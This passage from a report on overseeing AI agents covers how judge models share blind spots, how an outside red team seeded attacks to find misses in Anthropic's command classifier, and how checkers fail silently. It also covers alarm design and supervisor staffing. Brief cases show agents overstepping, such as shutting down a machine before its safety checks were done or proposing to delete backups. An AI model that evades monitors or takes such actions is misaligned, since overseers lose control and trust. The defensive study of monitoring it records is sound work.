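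Shared mistakes matter most when one model judges another, because a judge that makes the same mistake will mark the wrong answer correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that all nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on a test with known answers. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

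A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but models with the right answer were often outvoted.

All these results come from exam questions and programming tasks, so they don't show how often two checkers would miss the same harmful refund, but they are a good reason to measure that overlap before paying for a second model. A second check is more likely to catch different mistakes if it uses a different method and different information. For instance, a ledger comparison doesn't depend on how a language model interprets a user's request.

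A second model can still be useful when it disagrees with the first. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. A company could likewise hold an irreversible action when two checkers disagree, but it should not take their agreement as proof that the action is safe.

### People as the second check

Anthropic's tester study makes it possible to measure this overlap between people and a classifier, because both judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The published counts give this table:

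| | People blocked it | People approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People blocked 13.6% of all the commands. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked 13.6% of the 116 that the classifier allowed, or about 16. They actually blocked six, or 5%. A gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such studies.

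Adding people to the classifier would therefore have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The most likely explanation is that some dangerous commands look harmless to everybody. Experienced supervisors might do better, but the company should measure how many of the checker's misses they catch. Their overall detection rate will probably be higher than that, so it would overstate how much they add.

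Under supervision by exception, people never see those six, but they can release actions that the checker was right to block. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier would have stopped, although they might have been more careful if they had seen a warning. For irreversible actions, the company could require a second person to agree before a supervisor overrules a block.

### An outside test

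People who write a checker's instructions tend to test it against the kinds of harm they already had in mind, and an outside tester may think of others. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and looked for ones that Anthropic's classifier missed. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and recommended changes, which Anthropic made.

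Apollo then tested the classifier on attacks it had kept from Anthropic, so Anthropic couldn't have adjusted the classifier to fit them. The improved version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

The headline fall in the miss rate, from 12% to 7%, covers both sets of attacks, including those Anthropic had seen. If the old version's miss rate on the secret attacks was also 12%, the new version's would be nearly 8% (half of the 12% that the old version missed, plus 2% of the 88% it caught). The difference is small, but a company that commissions a test like this should ask for the result on the secret cases alone.

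Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the pilot's methods and lessons but gives no miss rates, so those come from the company whose product was tested. Apollo also sells its own monitoring product. An auditor with the right to publish its own figures would make the results easier to trust.

One of Apollo's lessons is about when a checker should step in. An agent might write a harmful script and run it an hour later. A checker that blocks such scripts when they are written will stop some work that would never have done harm, but one that waits until they run has only one chance to catch them. Seeded tests should therefore record when the checker reacted as well as whether it did.

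### When the checker stops without anyone noticing

A checker can also stop working altogether, as the alarm software in an Ohio control room did on 14 August 2003, the day of a blackout that cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reconstructs the afternoon at the utility, FirstEnergy:

- Shortly after 2:14 p.m., the alarm software stalled while processing an alarm. New data piled up behind it, and the operators received no more alarms.
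- At 2:41 p.m., the server that ran the software failed. The software moved automatically to a backup server, still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.
- Both failures sent automatic pages to the IT staff, who didn't tell the operators.
- At 3:05 p.m., the first of three high-voltage lines failed after touching a tree.
- At 3:08 p.m., the IT staff finished restarting the main server. Its diagnostics showed that all the expected programs were running, so they believed they had fixed it, but the alarms were still frozen.
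- At 3:42 p.m., an operator told the IT staff that the alarms weren't working. By then all three lines were out.

There had been other signs. Charts in the control room kept scrolling, but the pens drew flat lines, and there is no record of anyone reporting it. A neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly tripped, and the operator dismissed the call as inaccurate or irrelevant without finding out why his own screens showed nothing. The operators didn't know they had lost their alarms, so they took the absence of alarms to mean nothing was wrong.

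NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, not to the alarm processor's failure. The IT staff knew that the servers had failed, but nobody made sure they told the operators, who needed to know that the alarms weren't working. A named owner of the alarm system could have been responsible for making sure the operators were told. The owner of an AI checker should likewise have to tell the control room whenever the checker stops, even if the repair seems to have worked.

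The usual technical remedy is a heartbeat, a signal that a program sends at regular intervals. A separate timer sounds an alarm if the signal doesn't arrive. But a program can keep sending heartbeats after it has stopped doing its real work. FirstEnergy's diagnostics similarly showed programs that were running but producing no alarms.

Grid control systems still fail in this way. NERC's *EMS Server Resource Deadlock* (2022) describes servers that locked up while their measured processor, memory, network and disk use stayed within limits. The automatic switch to a backup never started, so staff had to switch manually. *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025), from PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, describes a network connection between control centres that appeared active but carried no data.

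A better heartbeat tests the whole path. Every minute, a small program submits a harmless version of a harmful action, using the same route as an agent. The checker should flag it and send an alert to the queue that feeds the supervisors' screens. The timer looks for the alert there and removes it. If two alerts in a row fail to arrive, the timer sounds an alarm that doesn't depend on the checker, its servers or its network. In FirstEnergy's control room, a test alarm like this would have revealed the stall within minutes, well before the first line failed.

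This heartbeat shows that the checker can flag one familiar action, but not that all agents are sending their actions to it. The company can find missing traffic by comparing the number of actions the live systems carried out with the number the checker examined. If the payment system issued 2,000 refunds and the checker examined 1,800, then 200 bypassed it.

A sudden silence can also be a sign that the checker has failed. The checker in the invented example raises about 2.8 alerts a minute, nearly all false. If alerts arrive at random and at a steady rate, fewer than one in a million five-minute periods should pass without one. If the agents are less active at night, the threshold for a suspicious silence must be longer then. This method would miss the failure of a single rule, because the other rules would keep raising alerts.

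### A test schedule

How often to run a test depends on how much harm could get through before the next one. The following schedule would suit the invented operation.

| When | Test | Result that requires action |
|---|---|---|
| Every minute | A safe harmful action through the whole path | Two in a row fail to raise an alert |
| Every hour | Compare the number of actions carried out with the number checked | Any difference that work in progress doesn't explain |
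| Every day | A few cases of each kind of harm, and an attempt to exceed each hard limit | The checker misses a case it normally catches, or a limit doesn't hold |
| Every week | 300 seeded cases, with results for each kind | A clear fall in detection for any kind |
| Every three months | About 3,500 reviews of passed actions in the riskiest classes, and new cases based on recent incidents | Any harmful action |
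| Every year, and before a major change | Outside testers with secret cases | A kind of harm that the company's own tests had missed |

The owner should decide in advance what happens after each failure. If the minute-by-minute test fails, for example, agents could stop taking irreversible actions until it passes again.

These intervals assume that nothing important has changed. A new model or prompt can suddenly change the checker's behaviour and make earlier test results invalid. When Anthropic published its comparison of auto mode with OpenAI's equivalent in August 2026, it noted that OpenAI had released a new version the week before, which could change the results. Apollo Research expects to repeat its tests periodically, and whenever a new version of a monitor comes out or the agents become riskier.

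The company should run the weekly set again after any of these changes:

- a new model for the checker, including an update by its supplier;
- an edit to the checker's prompt, rules, exceptions or inputs;
- a new model, tool or permission for the agents;
- a change to the servers or network that connect the agents to the checker.

An organization that updates its automated checker should run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the results case by case. Two separate sets of 300 cases can't reliably distinguish a detection rate of 85% from one of 80%, but the difference is easier to see when both versions run on the same 300. If the new version misses 20 cases that the old one caught and catches only five that the old one missed, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone should read the new misses even if the overall rate has improved, since they may all involve the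 same kind of harm.

The people who edit the checker's prompt should not see all of the test cases. Otherwise they will tend to tune it to those cases, and the score will rise faster than the checker improves. The new version should also spend a day judging live actions without blocking any, while the old version stays in use. A day's traffic is enough to measure the false-alarm rate closely, so supervisors won't be surprised by twice as many alerts after the switch.

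If a supplier can replace the model without notice, the company can't test the new version before its agents depend on it. The company should ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes. If the supplier refuses, the results of the daily cases may be the first sign of a change, so the company should run more of them.

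## Designing the screens and alarms

A supervisor who receives an alert usually knows nothing about what the agent has been doing. Within a minute or so, the supervisor has to work out what the agent is trying to do, what it has already changed, what it will do next, how long remains before that can't be undone, and how to stop it. The screen should show all of this without making the supervisor search for it.

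Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. A supervisor can fail at any level. One supervisor may see that five payment servers are out of service without realising that the sixth now carries every payment. Another may realise this but not foresee that the agent is about to switch off the sixth.

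| Question | Level | What the screen should show |
|---|---|---|
| What has the agent changed? | Perception | Each change, as measured on the live systems |
| What is it trying to do? | Comprehension | The original request, beside the steps taken so far |
| What will it do next? | Projection | The proposed action and everything it would affect |
| How long until nobody can undo it? | Projection | The time left, and how long an undo takes |
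| How do I stop it? | Control, not awareness | Stop and rollback buttons that name what they affect |

Gaube, Langer and colleagues point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that people can intervene only if they understand that action is needed and have enough control to take it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues cite two more conditions from earlier research: the person must be fit to work and must want to do the job properly. A tedious screen can reduce that motivation.

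### What goes on the screen

Supervisors need a view of all the agents so that they can choose which one to examine. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes such a view for a programmer who runs several coding agents at once. Each task has a card in a column marked Done, Running Now or Next. The card of a running task lists the files the agent has touched, with a one-line summary that the software generates from logs. If the agent needs an answer, the card turns yellow and blinks, and the question appears in a bubble. The dashboard also draws attention to errors and long periods of inactivity.

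This works well for agents that get stuck. But an agent that keeps refunding the wrong customers asks no questions, returns no errors and never goes quiet, so its card would look normal. An overview for live systems also needs signals from outside the agent, such as recent blocks by the checker or an unusual number of refunds. When there are a hundred agents, the overview should group their cards by the system affected, so supervisors can see when two agents are changing the same network.

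Selecting a card should open the agent's trajectory. *MyAG* (2026), a framework for building agent systems, displays a trajectory as a tree on the left of the screen, with a node for each language model call and each action, and shows details of the selected step on the right. The tree also includes systems nested inside other systems, which would help a supervisor follow work that one agent has delegated to another. MyAG also charts processing time and usage, but those charts are more useful to a developer than to someone deciding whether to stop a refund. A supervisor's timeline should highlight the steps that changed something and collapse the rest, because an agent may make 200 tool calls during an incident and change only three things.

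The next element is a preview of the systems that the proposed action would affect. It should use the company's own inventory and current measurements, because a preview written by the agent would leave out any system the agent had overlooked.

Beside the preview, the supervisor needs to see the rule or judgement that triggered the alert, the exact command, and the user's request in its original words. The supervisor also needs any record that could prove the alert right or wrong, such as the customer's order when a refund looks suspicious.

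The controls should let the supervisor refuse one action, pause one agent, or pause every agent that does the same kind of work. Each button should be labeled with what it will stop. A rollback button should also list what it can't undo. For example, it might restore a network setting, but it can't recall a sent email.

### Showing the measured state

After a supervisor pauses an agent, the screen might read "Agent paused" because the agent has stopped, or only because the software has sent the command. Confusing a command with its result contributed to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

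At Three Mile Island, a relief valve in the reactor's cooling system opened when pressure rose but failed to close when it fell. The President's Commission on the accident found that the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close it. The operators concluded that the valve was closed, and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours. They also cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because they worried that the system was becoming too full. The Commission concluded that if they had left that supply alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

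According to the President's Commission, the plant had added the light because the valve had also stuck open a year earlier. But the light couldn't detect the same failure if it happened again. The light wasn't the only cause of the accident. The operators didn't act on signs of a problem from other instruments, and their training hadn't prepared them for what happened.

Like that light, an agent's report that it has restarted a server may mean only that the agent sent the command and received no error. The screen should get the server's condition from the server itself, and whether a refund was made from the payment processor's ledger. When Microsoft's agent shut down a virtual machine after three of its five safety checks, a count of completed checks taken from the logs would have revealed the problem that a line reading "safety checks complete" would have hidden.

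Measurements can fail too. At Three Mile Island, several instruments went off scale during the accident, so the operators lost information they needed to diagnose the problem. A screen should display the age of each reading and change to "unknown" when readings stop arriving. If it keeps displaying the last value, a server that failed ten minutes ago can still look healthy. Where a mistake would be serious, the screen can show two measurements that ought to agree, such as a server's reported status and the number of payments passing through it.

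### How many alarms a person can handle

Oil refineries and chemical plants have long struggled with excessive alarms. EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and ISA-18.2, an American standard, set out the usual practice for managing them. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) draws on both. It defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act.

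By that definition, many of the 4,083 alerts that the invented operation's checker raises each day shouldn't be alarms. If the checker has blocked a restart and the agent has moved on to other work, the supervisor has nothing to do. A simple way to apply the definition is to write down the supervisor's response before adding any new alert, and to keep the alert out of the control room if nobody can name one.

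The Safety Centre gives these targets for each operator's console:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them, for example at more than ten in ten minutes, and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. These figures come from the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 and the third edition of EEMUA 191. A company that adopts them should check them against the fourth edition of EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

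These targets are realistic for normal operation but much harder to meet during an emergency. In *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, Reising and Montgomery (2005) collected data from 37 consoles, mostly in North American refineries and petrochemical plants. About a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, and about another quarter averaged between one and two. But 24 of the 37 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. Only two never had more than 20 alarms in ten minutes, and Reising and Montgomery couldn't tell whether those two had better alarm systems or had avoided trouble. Companies tended to submit data from their better consoles, so the industry was probably doing worse overall.

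The limit of ten alarms in ten minutes has some experimental support. Researchers timed operators in videos of simulated emergencies and estimated that responding to an alarm took about 49 seconds on average. Earlier research on workload suggested keeping people busy for no more than 80% of the time, which would let an operator handle about one alarm per minute.

The average of one alarm in ten minutes is based on the Safety Centre's estimate that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. A server may recover from a restart in seconds, so supervisors of agents might manage a higher rate. The Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust the figures to their own circumstances.

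The 4,083 alerts a day average 28 every ten minutes, far too many for one person under any of these assumptions. Suppose the control room receives only alerts about actions that nobody could undo in time, and those make up 5% of the total. That leaves about 204 a day, or 1.4 every ten minutes, which one person could manage.

Alerts can arrive at a comfortable rate and still include too few real problems to keep supervisors attentive. If one alert in 49 is real and alerts arrive every ten minutes, a supervisor sees about one real alert per eight-hour shift. The company therefore has to reduce false alarms as well as the total number of alerts.

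Supervisors also need to know which alert to open first. The Safety Centre recommends that about 80% of alarms have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. At those rates, about ten of the 204 daily alerts would have high priority. The company should base priority on the possible damage and the time left to prevent it. If it used the checker's confidence instead, an almost certain $5 mistake would rank above a possible deletion of the backups.

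### Alarm floods

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The investigation report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, describes so many alarms that operators responded less effectively. The control panel graphics gave them no overview of the process. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The lessons in IChemE's *Milford Haven incident summary* include documenting the operator's response to each alarm and limiting alarms to a number the operator can monitor.

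HPOG's *Alarm handling* quotes figures from Andrew Hopkins's book about the Longford gas plant in Australia, where operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day. During one incident, they received 8,500, at a rate of 12 a minute. HPOG warns that operators who face as few as ten alarms a minute in an emergency quickly abandon the alarm list to reduce stress, which means they no longer respond to urgent alarms any more than to trivial ones.

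AI agents could produce a flood of alarms faster than a refinery because they retry blocked actions. Suppose the company's payment database slows down and 60 agents that depend on it all try to restart it. The checker blocks each attempt and the agents try again, producing 300 alerts in five minutes. Number 140 on the list is an alert about another agent, which has noticed that the database is short of disk space and proposes to delete the backups.

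### Grouping and suppression

InstrumentationTools' *Alarm System Management*, a forum page, names the main ways control systems shorten an alarm list. Each can hide something a supervisor needs to see.

| Technique | What it does | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping | Combines related alerts into one | A different problem that resembles the others |
| First-up alarm | Highlights the earliest alert in a burst | The real cause, if its alert came later |
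| Eclipsing | Replaces a warning with a more serious one about the same thing | How quickly the problem got worse |
| Suppression by operating mode | Silences alerts that staff expect during maintenance, for example | A real fault during maintenance, or afterwards if nobody ends the mode |
| Shelving | Lets the operator silence a nuisance alert for a limited time | A real problem that triggers the same alert |
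| Load shedding | Drops less important alerts during a flood | A serious alert that has the wrong priority |

In the database example, grouping alerts by the system affected could reduce 301 alerts to one, marked "payment database: 61 agents", which would hide the proposal to delete the backups. Grouping by both system and type of action would give two entries, one for the 300 restart attempts and one for the proposed deletion. The company should also exempt irreversible actions from grouping and suppression, so that each has its own alert.

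Having no way to suppress alarms is also dangerous. More than 100 alarms went off early in the Three Mile Island accident, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. The firm that designed the plant had recognised this danger but never resolved it.

A few faulty alarms often cause most of the noise, so engineers should fix those before they suppress any alarms. HPOG describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms accounted for 85% of alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, which reduced the average rate by 26%. The rate had been one a minute, so operators still received about seven alarms every ten minutes. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting the EEMUA recommendations may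 mean cutting alarms by a factor of ten, and that organisations struggle to do this without leaving operators less aware of what is happening.

Whichever techniques the company uses, the screen should show how many alerts are hidden and why, and each suppression should expire unless somebody renews it. Engineers can check whether the rules are safe with a seeded test, in which they simulate a flood of alerts, add one harmful action of a different kind, and see whether its alert reaches a supervisor.

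### Whether screens and explanations help people catch errors

The advice so far comes mostly from accidents and engineering practice. Researchers have only recently begun to study how people use screens to oversee AI, and their studies are small.

Faas and colleagues held workshops with four groups of three experts in psychology or computer science. The experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exam exercises, each with 41 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they looked for the AI's particular weaknesses or focused on borderline cases.

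The groups then designed their ideal screens on paper. They wanted to understand their own responsibilities, see how the AI reached its decisions, contribute something meaningful, and exchange views with other overseers and with the AI. Faas and colleagues derived twelve design considerations from the workshops and from psychological research on work. The workshops are useful evidence of what keeps people engaged, but a screen that people enjoy using won't necessarily help them catch more errors.

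*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, a long list of steps with summaries in between, participants missed small errors that had large effects. In tests of three alternative designs, focusing on the agent's steps gave people useful context but could also justify relying on the agent too much. With the last design, which set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed, people found errors faster and became more confident, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

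Faster detection may matter more in a control room than it did in that study. If a supervisor has 30 seconds and an error takes 45 to find, a display that cuts the time to 25 could let them catch it. But greater confidence could lead the supervisor to close the alert before reaching the error. The study doesn't show which effect would be stronger under time pressure.

Confidence was also a poor guide to performance in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). Its 36 participants oversaw agents that wrote code. They were about equally confident on every task, even though the share of defects they found varied widely. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. A visible failure could make them look more closely, but the extra attention didn't always last.

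The study concludes that people need help recognising when the evidence they have can't support the conclusion they are about to draw. A screen could help by listing what nobody has checked. On a refund alert, "order record not checked" might be more useful than another paragraph of the agent's reasoning in favour of the refund.

Two further results suggest modest expectations for screen design. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of methods for overseeing computer-use agents. The choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on how well they corrected them. If that holds for live systems, deciding which actions reach a supervisor matters more than how the screen presents them. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes a screen for observing and steering several agents. It reports encouraging results from a user study but notes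 that the participants were few and similar to one another. Its steering experiment used an automated manager, so it didn't show whether a person could steer the agents.

The company can test explanations by showing them on a random half of seeded alerts and comparing how many harmful actions supervisors catch with and without them. It should also compare how many harmless actions supervisors refuse and how long they take to decide. Supervisors' opinions of the explanations are worth collecting, but can't replace these measurements.

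To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80%, the company needs about 290 harmful test alerts for each version, which takes nearly four months at five a day. Replaying old alerts in a training room would be quicker, but supervisors would have to review 48 false alerts for each test alert to keep harm as rare as usual, which would take about 240 hours of their time in total.

### An alert screen for the invented operation

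Suppose an engineer asks an agent in the evening to install a security update on the six payment servers. By 3:14 a.m., the agent has taken five out of service and returned none. It proposes taking the sixth out of service, and the checker holds the action and alerts a supervisor. A poor screen would show "Agent 31 requests: disable pay-06. Risk: medium", with a button to allow it.

A better screen begins with the consequence: "This would stop all card payments." Below that, it shows the measured state of the servers, from a reading taken eight seconds ago: five are out of service, and the sixth is handling 40 payments a minute. Next comes the engineer's request in its original words, then a timeline that shows the five earlier shutdowns and collapses the steps in which the agent only read data.

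The next part of the screen shows the timing. The action is on hold, and the system will refuse it if nobody answers within ten minutes. If the supervisor allows it, payments will stop immediately, and returning a server to service will take at least four minutes, long enough to lose about 160 payments. The evidence panel shows the rule that triggered the alert: at least one payment server must be working. It also shows that nobody has checked whether the five updated servers work.

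The agent's explanation appears at the bottom, under the label "Agent's account, not verified", so the supervisor sees the measurements first.

The main buttons are labelled "Refuse", "Refuse and pause agent 31" and "Allow once". "Allow once" is set apart from the others and takes effect after five seconds, so a supervisor who presses it out of habit can cancel. A separate button tests server 1 and returns it to service if it passes.

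If the supervisor refuses the action and pauses the agent, the screen first reads "Pause command sent". It changes to "Agent 31 paused" only when the live systems' own logs show that the agent's actions have stopped and its access has been turned off. If that confirmation doesn't arrive within ten seconds, the screen reads "Pause not confirmed" and a high-priority alarm sounds.

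## Calculating how many supervisors are needed

Supervisors have ten minutes to answer the alert about the sixth payment server. If they are all busy with other alerts for that time, the system refuses the action and payments continue. But nobody learns that five servers are out of service, and agent 31 keeps running. How often this happens depends mainly on how many supervisors are on duty.

There are three common ways to calculate that number, and the right one depends on how the company organises the work.

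| Method | What the company has to know | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-out | How long an agent can work alone, and how long each intervention takes | Each person looks after a fixed group of agents |
| Queueing | Alerts per hour, minutes per alert, and how long an alert can wait | A shared team answers alerts from all the agents |
| Minimum crew | Which jobs an emergency requires at the same moment | Alerts are rare, but people must be there when one comes |

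### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can run effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from two quantities. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort (*IE*), usually measured as time, is what a person spends on getting it working properly again. Fan-out is then

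*NT* / *IE* + 1

If an agent can work alone for 54 minutes and then needs six minutes of attention, one person can look after ten. The person attends to one agent while the other nine work.

Neglect time is easy to overestimate. Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot can move quickly towards its target and yet be heading into a dead end. They also note that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time without making it more useful. An agent that closes security warnings all night without asking for help seems to have a long neglect time, even if half its verdicts are wrong. The company should measure neglect time up to the point when somebody who knew the facts would have stepped in, which may be long before the agent asks for help.

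Interaction effort also grows with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one is doing. Instead of relying on the formula, Olsen and Goodrich suggest adding robots until the results stop improving, or giving someone more robots than anyone could manage and counting how many work acceptably at any moment.

The formula assumes that a robot gets attention as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time (*WT*):

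*NT* / (*IE* + *WT*) + 1

Some of this waiting occurs because the operator is busy with another vehicle, and the rest because the operator hasn't noticed that a vehicle needs help. To measure both, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed the problem. Dealing with the problem took 82 seconds.

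Including these waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the software gave. The reduction was 36% under supervision by exception, in which the software armed and fired weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. The group that received the software's advice on rescheduling did worst. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

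If the same reductions applied to the ten agents above, one person could look after only three to six. However, each percentage is based on only three people, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying their results to other work. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) also finds the older fan-out models too optimistic, partly because their variables mix up what the robot can do with how the person behaves.

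Suppose 100 agents produce the invented operation's 4,083 daily alerts, or about one per agent every 35 minutes. A person needs six minutes per alert to read the timeline, check a record or two, decide, and note the reason. Fan-out is then just under six, and the 100 agents need 17 people. This would work if the alerts came at even intervals. Real alerts bunch together, and the fan-out formula can't predict how long they will wait, because the wait depends on the number of people.

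### Alerts that share a queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can predict how long alerts will wait. At six minutes each, 4,083 alerts a day take 24,498 minutes of work. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the alerts keep about 17.01 people busy around the clock. This number is the load, *A*. With only 17 people on duty, the backlog would grow for as long as the operation ran.

Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies a formula from call centres, Erlang C, to people who help self-driving cars remotely. It gives the chance that a request has to wait when *N* people are on duty:

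*X* / (*S* + *X*)

Here *X* is (*A*^*N* / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *A*), and *S* is the sum of *A*^*k* / *k*! for every *k* from 0 to *N* − 1. Multiplying the result by the handling time and dividing by *N* − *A* gives the average wait. For the invented operation:

| Seats | Time each person is busy | Alerts that wait | Average wait over all alerts | Alerts a day that wait more than ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
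| 18 | 95% | 75% | 4.5 minutes | About 590 |
| 20 | 85% | 39% | 47 seconds | About 11 |
| 22 | 77% | 18% | 13 seconds | Fewer than 1 |
| 25 | 68% | 5% | 2 seconds | Almost none |

Going from 18 seats to 20 removes most of the waiting, so a company concerned only with delays might choose 20 or 22. The reason to have 25 is the operators' workload. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time, and keeping below 70% takes at least 25 seats. The 80% limit used in the research on alarm rates would allow 22.

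Handling time matters as much as the number of alerts. If supervisors spent 30 seconds on each alert instead of six minutes, four seats would be enough. A company should time its own supervisors on real alerts, including ones that take a long time to handle, before hiring anybody.

Erlang C assumes that alerts arrive independently and at a steady average rate, and that anyone on duty can handle any of them. Few operations meet these conditions. If the busiest hours bring one and a half times the average number of alerts, the load rises to 25.5 and even 25 people fall behind. The calculation should therefore use each hour's alert rate, and the number of seats can vary over the day.

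Specialised teams also need more people. Suppose half the alerts concern payments, the other half concern networks, and nobody handles both. Two teams of 13 would leave 11% of alerts waiting, although together they have one more seat than the shared team. Bringing that share below 5% would take about 30 seats in total. Training some supervisors to handle both kinds of alert would reduce the number of extra seats needed.

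### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses a queue of this kind. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one person for every 43 cars, but the assistants don't watch the cars. A car sends a question when it meets something ambiguous, and the software assigns it to a free assistant with the right training. The assistant may confirm what is in the road or suggest a path, and is then free for the next question. The car keeps driving itself and can reject the advice. Some of the 70 belong to a separate team that deals with collisions and the police.

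Waymo gave more detail to US Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven self-driving companies that month. Waymo wrote that its assistants answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests for help before an assistant responds. Waymo forecasts requests by city and time of day to decide how many assistants it needs, but keeps the number of requests confidential.

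All seven companies refused to say how often their staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Markey argues that the public can't judge how autonomous the cars are without this figure. Waymo replies that the raw number of requests reveals little about its driving system, since the car would have managed without help in most cases. Waymo has a point about the driving, but nobody outside the company can work out how busy the assistants are. The published ratio of 43 cars per assistant would fit whether the 70 assistants were busy 70% of the time or 7%. If each answer takes 20 seconds, they would answer about one question for every 2.7 miles the fleet drives in the first case and one for every 27 miles in the second.

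The companies were more open about network delay. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, although Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. At Waymo, the delay is 150 milliseconds for remote assistants in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines, who make up about half of the total. Markey's office considers the longer delay a safety risk and notes that no federal standard sets a limit. It also objects that Waymo requires its overseas staff to hold a local driving licence instead of an American one.

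For staffing, the time a request spends waiting for a free person matters far more than a quarter-second network delay. Markey had asked for the average and longest delays between a car's request and a person starting on it. Waymo gave an average for the whole exchange but no worst case. A company that buys remote supervision should ask for the longest waits, because an average of a few seconds can include waits of several minutes.

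A quick answer can also be wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined a case in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out. Markey's office says the NTSB found that the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The account doesn't establish why the assistant was wrong, or whether delay or a lack of local knowledge contributed. The case shows that a car's ability to reject bad advice can fail to prevent a mistake, presumably because the car had no better information about the bus.

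Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate remote assistance and is preparing legislation.

### When alerts arrive together

In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm this. Waymo said afterwards that the power cut caused a spike in these requests, and that delays in answering them added to the congestion. Because the same event triggered these requests, the assumption that requests arrive independently no longer held.

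Goodall estimates that if every car in the United States drove itself and needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours, a figure from Waymo's 2018 tests in California, about 19,000 remote operators could support the whole country. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in the Boston area at any moment. If all of them needed a driver at once, the Boston area alone would need more than seven times that many operators.

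In the invented operation, if alerts doubled to 340 an hour, the team of 25 could handle only 250 and would fall behind by about 90 an hour. After one hour, a new alert would wait about 22 minutes for a supervisor. If the rate then returned to normal, clearing the backlog would take another 68 minutes.

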